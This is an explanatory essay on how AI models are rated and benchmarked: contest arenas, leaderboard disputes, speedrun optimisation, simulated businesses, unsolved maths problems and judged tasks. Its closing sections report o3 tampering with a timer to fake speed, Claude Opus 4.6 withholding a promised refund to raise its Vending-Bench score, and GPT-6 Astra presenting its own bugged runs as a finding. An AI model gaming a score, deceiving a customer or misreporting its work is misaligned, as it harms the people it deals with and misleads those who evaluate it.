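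Across 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. Its estimated strength was 5.64, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 7.97. The next strongest models were GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86, though their order is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 equals 104 Elo points, which gives GPT-5.5 a 64% chance of winning a direct comparison. The intervals are wide partly because each game identifies only a winner, which Murphy acknowledges slows the measurement.

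Murphy argues that the game is unlikely to saturate because a new model can always beat the current leader. The formula supports this as long as the opponents are strong. A model ten times as strong as GPT-5.5 would win 90% of its games against six models with a strength of 1, which would leave little room for a better model to score higher. Against six models as good as GPT-5.5, it would win only 63%. Murphy accepts that the benchmark could saturate if new models stopped improving at the game, since the leaders would then trade wins. The ratings wouldn't show whether the models had stopped improving in general or whether general improvement no longer helped them win.

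Contests between models should resist contamination because the models face adaptive opponents instead of fixed tasks, so there is no answer key to memorise. But Murphy has published the game logs, including pitches and the reasons for votes. A developer could train a model on the pitches that won over particular opponents, much as developers can train a model on a type of question without seeing the test itself. Murphy's paper doesn't test how much this would help.

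In finals between models from different companies, voters were also biased, being 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Anthropic finalists. OpenAI's models took the top three places, and this bias may have contributed to their lead. It can't explain the whole lead, because voters from other companies chose OpenAI finalists about 61% of the time.

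### Game Arena and the human-vote arena

In Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, models play games whose rules determine the winner. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. They fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the results, giving each game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356. Given its 63-point rating lead, Carbon should take about 59% of the match points against Argon.

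Game Arena saves money much as an adaptive test does. In most games, it plans up to 40 matches for each pair of models, but schedules fewer once the confidence that one model is better exceeds 95%. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their planned matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The matches cost $1.44 million, whereas a full schedule would have cost $3.81 million. When the researchers replayed an earlier chess tournament with this method, 1,462 of the 6,120 games reproduced the full ranking almost exactly (rank correlation 0.997).

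Some of the games have their own ceiling. Perfect play in checkers always leads to a draw, and in Four in a Row the first player can always win. Two models that played these games perfectly would tie overall, even if one was far more capable.

The older arena relies on human judgement. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and either votes for the better answer or marks them as tied or both bad.

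| | Game Arena | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten games with fixed rules | Any prompt a visitor writes |
| Who or what decides the result | The rules of the game | The visitor |
| What can change besides the models | Game software | Prompts, voters and voting rules |
| What limits headroom | Perfect play in simpler games | Differences that voters can't see or don't care about |

The two arenas can rank the same models differently. In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text scores, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1505 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 1493, so voters would prefer Opus about 52% of the time. In Game Arena, Gemini is rated 119 points higher and should take about 66% of the points in games against Opus. On the human-vote leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 is only one point above Opus 4.6, though it joined four months later. Visitors' everyday prompts may not require whatever extra ability Fable 5 has.

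### When one rating is not enough

Giving each model a single rating assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Contest results aren't always transitive. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even result for every pair.

The ratings then depend on which other models take part. If two more models join and play exactly like B, A gets two more opponents that it usually beats, and C gets two more that it usually loses to. Refitting the ratings puts A 113 points above C, although C still wins 70% of its games against A.

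Combining different games can hide even larger differences. Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are practically equal in Game Arena's overall ranking, at 147.5 and 146.9. But Grok is 595 points ahead in chess, where it is expected to take 97% of the points, and Opus is 802 points ahead in checkers, where it is expected to take 99%. The overall rating therefore barely predicts the result in either game. The order of the models is more robust. When Plomecka and colleagues combined the games in six other ways, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

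### Drift and fixed opponents

Like abilities in item response theory, ratings have no natural zero, so each arena has to choose its own reference point. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, sets the rating of the model whose name comes first alphabetically at 1000. Ratings from different arenas therefore can't be compared.

Ratings within one arena can also drift. In the original Elo system, players exchange points, so arrivals and departures change the average. Suppose ten models have an average rating of 1200. A newcomer enters at 1200, loses 200 points to them and leaves. The ten models now average 1220 even though they haven't improved.

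Game Arena uses a fixed group of models to keep its whole rating scale from drifting. Between its first release, with 23 models, and its second, with 39, Plomecka and colleagues kept the average rating of 15 unchanged entries constant. None of those 15 moved more than one place relative to the others. Fixing the average doesn't keep each model's rating constant, and some changed noticeably. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 243 to 222, while Claude Opus 5 stayed at about 247. New opponents could have exposed weaknesses in the two GPT models, but the researchers had also rerun eight of the original entries with updated software.

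*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares every new model with the same 20 opponents, so a model's score doesn't depend on which models are tested later. Each new model requires 1,400 comparisons. The scores remain comparable only if the AI judge, its instructions and the scoring software also stay the same.

Fixed opponents have to cover the range of ability being tested. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated 24 chess programs using games against fixed opponents, but these games could not separate programs below a rating of about 1500, and half of the programs ended up at that floor.

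Relying on a single opponent is riskier still. *CHSM8* (2026) first rated chess models by their results against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to play at a level of 2000. Matilda, the top model, was rated 3009, which means it dropped only about 3 points in 1,000 games. When the researchers used results against several opponents, Matilda's rating fell to 2674, while their own models rose by about 115 points. Matilda had been particularly good at beating the weakened Stockfish. To keep ratings comparable over many years, an arena therefore needs several fixed opponents at different levels, and it has to add stronger ones before new models beat all the old ones.

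### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most prominent dispute over contest ratings concerns which results companies publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

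Picking the best of several scores favours luck as well as quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrated this with two identical submissions of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the error margins overlapped. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company that can choose the higher score still benefits from the noise.

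The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in.

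The gain depends on how much the scores vary. If all the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 11 points, as in the experiment with identical copies, the highest of 27 scores will be about 22 points too high on average. For the best of 10 versions to gain 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 65 points, far more than 11. LMArena is therefore probably right that 100 points is an overestimate, but even 22 points can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

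New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not a real advantage in pleasing voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on three mixtures of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the ArenaHard results. The experiment is still good evidence that a company can tune a model to the kinds of prompts Arena visitors write, but it doesn't show how far such a model would rise on the leaderboard.

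The critics also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Because the prompts change over time, a retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts while its rivals are tested on new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking.

LMArena denied favouring large companies and said its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised clearer information about retired models and a label for scores from heavily pre-tested ones. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes. The tag addresses lucky scores, but it doesn't meet the critics' demand that the arena publish the results of every private version.

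In May 2026, according to the changelog, Arena also began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder. It warned that scores might shift slightly, and it corrected for two biases in these votes, which favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat.

### What a win rate leaves out

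A win rate shows which of two models did better, but not whether either did well. If every model improved by the same amount, all the ratings would stay the same.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters rejected both models' answers more often over time but still preferred the same models. They studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Overall, 17% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points per month. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model did not change.

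Harder prompts don't seem to explain this, because the trend also appeared on easy prompts and after the researchers controlled for prompt type. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. People probably came to expect more as they got used to better models. Over the same period, the models in the arena improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

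Fixed models can be used to correct for changing expectations as well as for drifting ratings. Chen and colleagues used other models' battles to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted it from each model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points per month to 0.19. The corrected votes measure a model's answers against a constant standard, but that standard is still what voters find acceptable, and voters may not notice when a convincing answer is wrong.

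## Open-ended tasks without a maximum score

An open-ended task has no maximum score. Unlike a contest between models, it records how far a model gets, often in a unit such as seconds or dollars. People use the term for four different designs: long games, optimisation tasks, simulated businesses and unsolved research problems. Each still has a limit, for example because a game ends or a simulated shop runs out of customers.

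### Long games scored by progress

In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, the player descends through randomly generated dungeon levels and has to start again after dying. A full game can take tens of thousands of turns. Paglieri and colleagues included it in BALROG (2024), a set of six games for testing language models. They measured progress by how deep the character went and how much experience it gained, rather than by the game's own points, because a player can collect plenty of points without getting closer to winning. They then used human games to convert this progress into a chance of winning. The best model at the time averaged about 1.5%.

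Partial credit of this kind can separate models that would all fail the complete game, but not models that always win, since they all score 100%. ARC-AGI-3 scores are also capped at 100%, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored 99.9%. Counting actions can still separate players that finish every level, but only until they find the shortest solutions.

Progress scores are also noisy, because one mistake can end a long run. A model with an 80% chance of surviving each dungeon level would complete 4 levels on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The average of five games would have a standard error of 2 levels, and halving that error would take 20 games in total. Extra games take a lot of compute, since the model reads the situation and chooses an action thousands of times in each.

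In 2021, DeepMind tried to avoid a fixed end point with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generated new goals as well as new levels. Goals combined simple conditions, such as standing near a purple ball or staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 such games. Scores from different games weren't comparable, so it scaled each one by the best score its own agents had achieved in that game, then compared agents across the whole distribution of games. Generating goals keeps the supply large, but the scale depends on the best known result, which may be far below the best possible one.

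### Optimisation against the best known result

Optimisation tasks openly use the best known result as a record to beat. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. The record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year and to 85.56 seconds by March 2026.

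The contest time can't reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. METR (2026) found that successful contributions since January 2025 each brought roughly the same percentage gain for roughly the same amount of human work. If the contest were close to a physical limit, gains should have become smaller or harder to find. The estimates of human work are rough, but they show no sign of a limit yet.

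METR uses a constrained version of the contest, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to assess new models because its pass-or-fail tasks became too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) then used the budget speedrun and an open-ended research task called Sunlight to assess Mythos 5.1.

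METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based primarily on its strong performance in the budget speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The speedrun could reveal a difference between two very strong models, but it is a single task. Five optimisation tasks changed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, so a large gain on one task should count for less than a similar gain across many.

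#### How the budget changes the ranking

A model can keep working on an optimisation task for as long as someone pays for it, so a score means little unless the reader knows the budget. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on another version of the contest, in which the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The models are allowed to change little besides the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights at each step. They start from 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Prime Intellect gives each result as the share of this 690-step gap that the model closed.

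| Prime Intellect's runs | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in prime-agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, in kimi-code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
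| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 days |

Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, but it worked three times as long. After 24 hours, its lead was 35 steps. Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished 87 steps behind it.

Prime Intellect therefore also compares the models at equal budgets, which readers can set in hours, experiments or output tokens. These budgets aren't interchangeable. GPT-5.6 Sol processed 2.9 billion tokens in 6.1 days, while Grok 4.5 processed 46 million in 2.7 days.

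The table shows only each model's best result, which favours models with more runs, much as private testing favoured some companies in Chatbot Arena.

The record also changes over time. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gave the human record as 2,990 steps and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten it with 2,930. That result closed 120% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 and the human record at the time, but only 52% of the gap to the later record of 2,600. Raw step counts are not affected by changes in the record, and they remain comparable provided the rules stay the same.

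Two agents produced those May results in two weeks with about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $42,000. Few outside groups could afford to repeat such a test several times.

#### Expenditure horizons

In its note, METR proposes including cost in the score. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which a human is.

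To find this point on the main speedrun, METR needed to know how much human progress costs. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. If an agent has improved the record by 1.2% after spending $3,000 and makes little further progress, its expenditure horizon is $3,000, because a human would also have achieved 1.2% for that amount.

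METR started six agents from the 85.56-second record and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks more efficient software would lower that cost. The cost of human improvements is equally uncertain. If a 1% improvement by humans actually cost $5,000, every agent's horizon would be longer, although METR expects the order of the models to stay much the same.

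There is also no horizon once an agent is better value than a human at every budget. METR would then report a model's cost per 1% improvement, which can still be used to rank models.

Random variation in training time produced some of the apparent progress. METR recorded each agent's best time so far, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to improve. When METR timed the two models' final programs again, neither program was faster than the starting point.

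This happens easily when an agent tries many changes and keeps the fastest. If single timings vary by 0.3 seconds and an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the fastest timing will be about 0.75 seconds below the average. That apparent gain of 0.9% would be worth about $2,200 of human work. Timing the final program again removes the error, but it can't show whether other people would want the change. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' contributions.

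Public records create a contamination problem as well. If a model knows the improvements people made after the starting point, it can copy them. Starting from the latest record avoids this, but AI agents may already have contributed to that record and made the improvements that such agents find most easily. METR therefore had to compromise on the starting point. It also didn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest.

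*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests a different skill, reproducing the known improvements. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the program behind one record and has to reproduce the next, with or without hints. This version isn't open-ended because the target is a known result, and a model that remembers the public code has an advantage.

### Simulated businesses scored by earnings

Vending-Bench, by Andon Labs, tests whether a model can run a business over a long period. The model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and restock the machine. In the second version, a run covers a simulated year and takes several thousand messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

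In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, which left much room for improvement. The estimate is not a strict maximum, but a single machine's limited slots and customers eventually cap earnings. A designer could raise the cap by adding machines, but the new balances would not be comparable with the old ones.

Results can vary widely between runs of the same model. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. A single lucky run can dominate the average. If four runs end at $500 and one at $9,000, the mean is $2,200 even though the typical run made nothing. Reporting the median and the worst run as well requires no extra runs and shows whether a model is reliable.

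Reinvested profits also exaggerate small differences in skill. If two models each start with $500 and reinvest everything for 52 weeks, a model earning 5% a week ends with about $6,300, while one earning 6% ends with about $10,300, or 64% more. But once both machines are fully stocked, even a large difference in skill may hardly change the balance.

### Unsolved problems as a test

Unsolved research problems have no answer that a model could have memorised. They can still serve as a test if a proposed answer is easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, is a 668 by 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a moment, but before 2026 nobody had found such a grid.

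This problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, an Epoch AI benchmark that grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Each problem has its own checking program, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In the standard test, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a model makes four attempts at each problem. It can write up to a million tokens per attempt, run programs and search the web. If the checking program accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the total.

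Requiring a checking program limits which problems can be used. Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions. It removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check, so even a perfect model might have scored zero.

#### Which solutions count

Mathematicians also have to decide whether a problem is worth including. Thomas Bloom, a member of the benchmark's editorial board, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that mathematical tastes differ widely, even within the board. The benchmark sorts its problems into tiers of significance because a simple count would give minor and major results equal weight.

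The first problem that AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had posed it with Paul Larson in 2019 and tried several times to solve it without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. It had already removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because no solution would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may be correct, but if organisers judge problems more strictly after AI has solved them, the count will understate progress. Organisers could prevent this by fixing the standard of notability before testing.

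Deciding who solved a problem is hard too. On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude. In September, it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A change in labeling policy can therefore raise the number of solutions credited to AI even when no more problems have been solved.

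Models also solve the problems under different conditions. Epoch AI sells access to its checking programs, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A company with access can make as many attempts as it likes, so its solutions aren't comparable with those from four attempts at a fixed length.

#### The same problems and the same budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give every AI system the same problems and the same budget. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. It may spend up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full test.

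GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). This leaves plenty of room for higher scores but makes comparisons unreliable. A system that solves two problems on average has a 13% chance of solving none in a given test, so a score of zero doesn't show that a system is weaker than Astra.

Each open problem also loses its value as a test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may already know the solution or find it online. The total then records when AI first solved each problem, but it doesn't show which later models could have solved it themselves. Evaluators can test competing models before publishing a solution, or add new problems as old ones are solved, although adding problems makes totals from different years harder to compare.

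### Realistic projects with a fixed maximum

A test made of realistic tasks can still have a maximum score. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so it can't exceed 100%.

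The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is 3.2 points, so the choice of projects can't explain its lead of about 20 points. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this result enough to show that the model can handle previously impossible tasks.

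The best score on the index is still 59 points below the maximum, although some projects may be impossible to pass because evaluators' standards vary. Work far better than the professional's earns no extra credit. A second rise of the same size would bring the best score to 80%, close to the ceiling that scores on every fixed test eventually reach.

Grading each project as pass or fail also hides how close the failures were. Epoch AI gives partial credit on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work. They warn that this score doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first and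 a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

When a model met the standard on one task, making basic charts, Epoch AI removed the task from the test and partly automated that step of its own work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but later averages then leave out something AI can do.

### What a gain is worth

Because the Remote Labor Index has a fixed maximum score, equal score gains need not be equal gains in capability. If all the projects were equally difficult Rasch items, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would correspond to a gain of 3.3 units of ability, but a further rise of 38.8 points, to 80.1%, would correspond to a gain of only 1.7 units.

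Removing the maximum score doesn't solve this problem, which Lewis finds in every existing measure of AI. Each second or dollar is the same amount of time or money, but it doesn't represent the same amount of ability. The NanoGPT record fell from 45 minutes to 3, then from 3 minutes to 85.56 seconds. The second improvement was smaller both in time saved (about a minute and a half against 42 minutes) and as a ratio (2.1 against 15), but it may have required more skill because people had already found the easy improvements. Similarly, the first success on a set of unsolved problems may matter more than the next ten.

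One remedy is to convert scores into something people care about directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so working with Fable 5 was about 1.8 times as fast on this task.

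A saving of 3.6 hours is easier to interpret than a percentage cut in running time, and interpreting it doesn't require assuming that each further cut is equally hard. But the figure comes from a single-task pilot and compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI. The saving might also change with a longer time limit, as the ranking did in Prime Intellect's runs.

### Weak judges and exploited rules

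Many kinds of work have no natural unit of measurement, so somebody has to judge the result. An imperfect judge limits how high scores can go. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good work and wrongly accepts 5% of bad work. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 94.1%. The second model makes a fifth as many errors but gains less than 4 points, and even a perfect model would score only 95%.

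Judges are likely to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly, especially when the work is beyond their ability. In one task that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge who read only the finished report could easily have accepted that conclusion. Using several independent judges would help with random errors, but not with a flaw that none of them would think to check for.

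Judged tests can also disagree about which model is best. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, in which a judge evaluates the finished work, and he contrasts these with fully objective tests. But human judges also score the Remote Labor Index, on which Fable 5.2 has almost twice the score of Opus 5.5, so the use of a judge can't fully explain Opus 5.5's lead on the other two. The tests contain different work, and their judges may also value different things.

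Automatic scoring avoids differences in taste but gives a model a precise rule to exploit. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, asked to make a program faster, sometimes tampered with the timing instead. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs told models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, and Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund that it deliberately never paid. The money it kept raised its score. A penalty for dishonesty would change that, but somebody would have to read thousands of messages and decide which were dishonest.

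For optimisation tasks, evaluators can run the final program again on a separate machine, where the model can't alter the timer. For mathematics, Lean comes closest to a grading method that stays reliable however strong the model is, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, since a model could otherwise prove an easier statement written by mistake.
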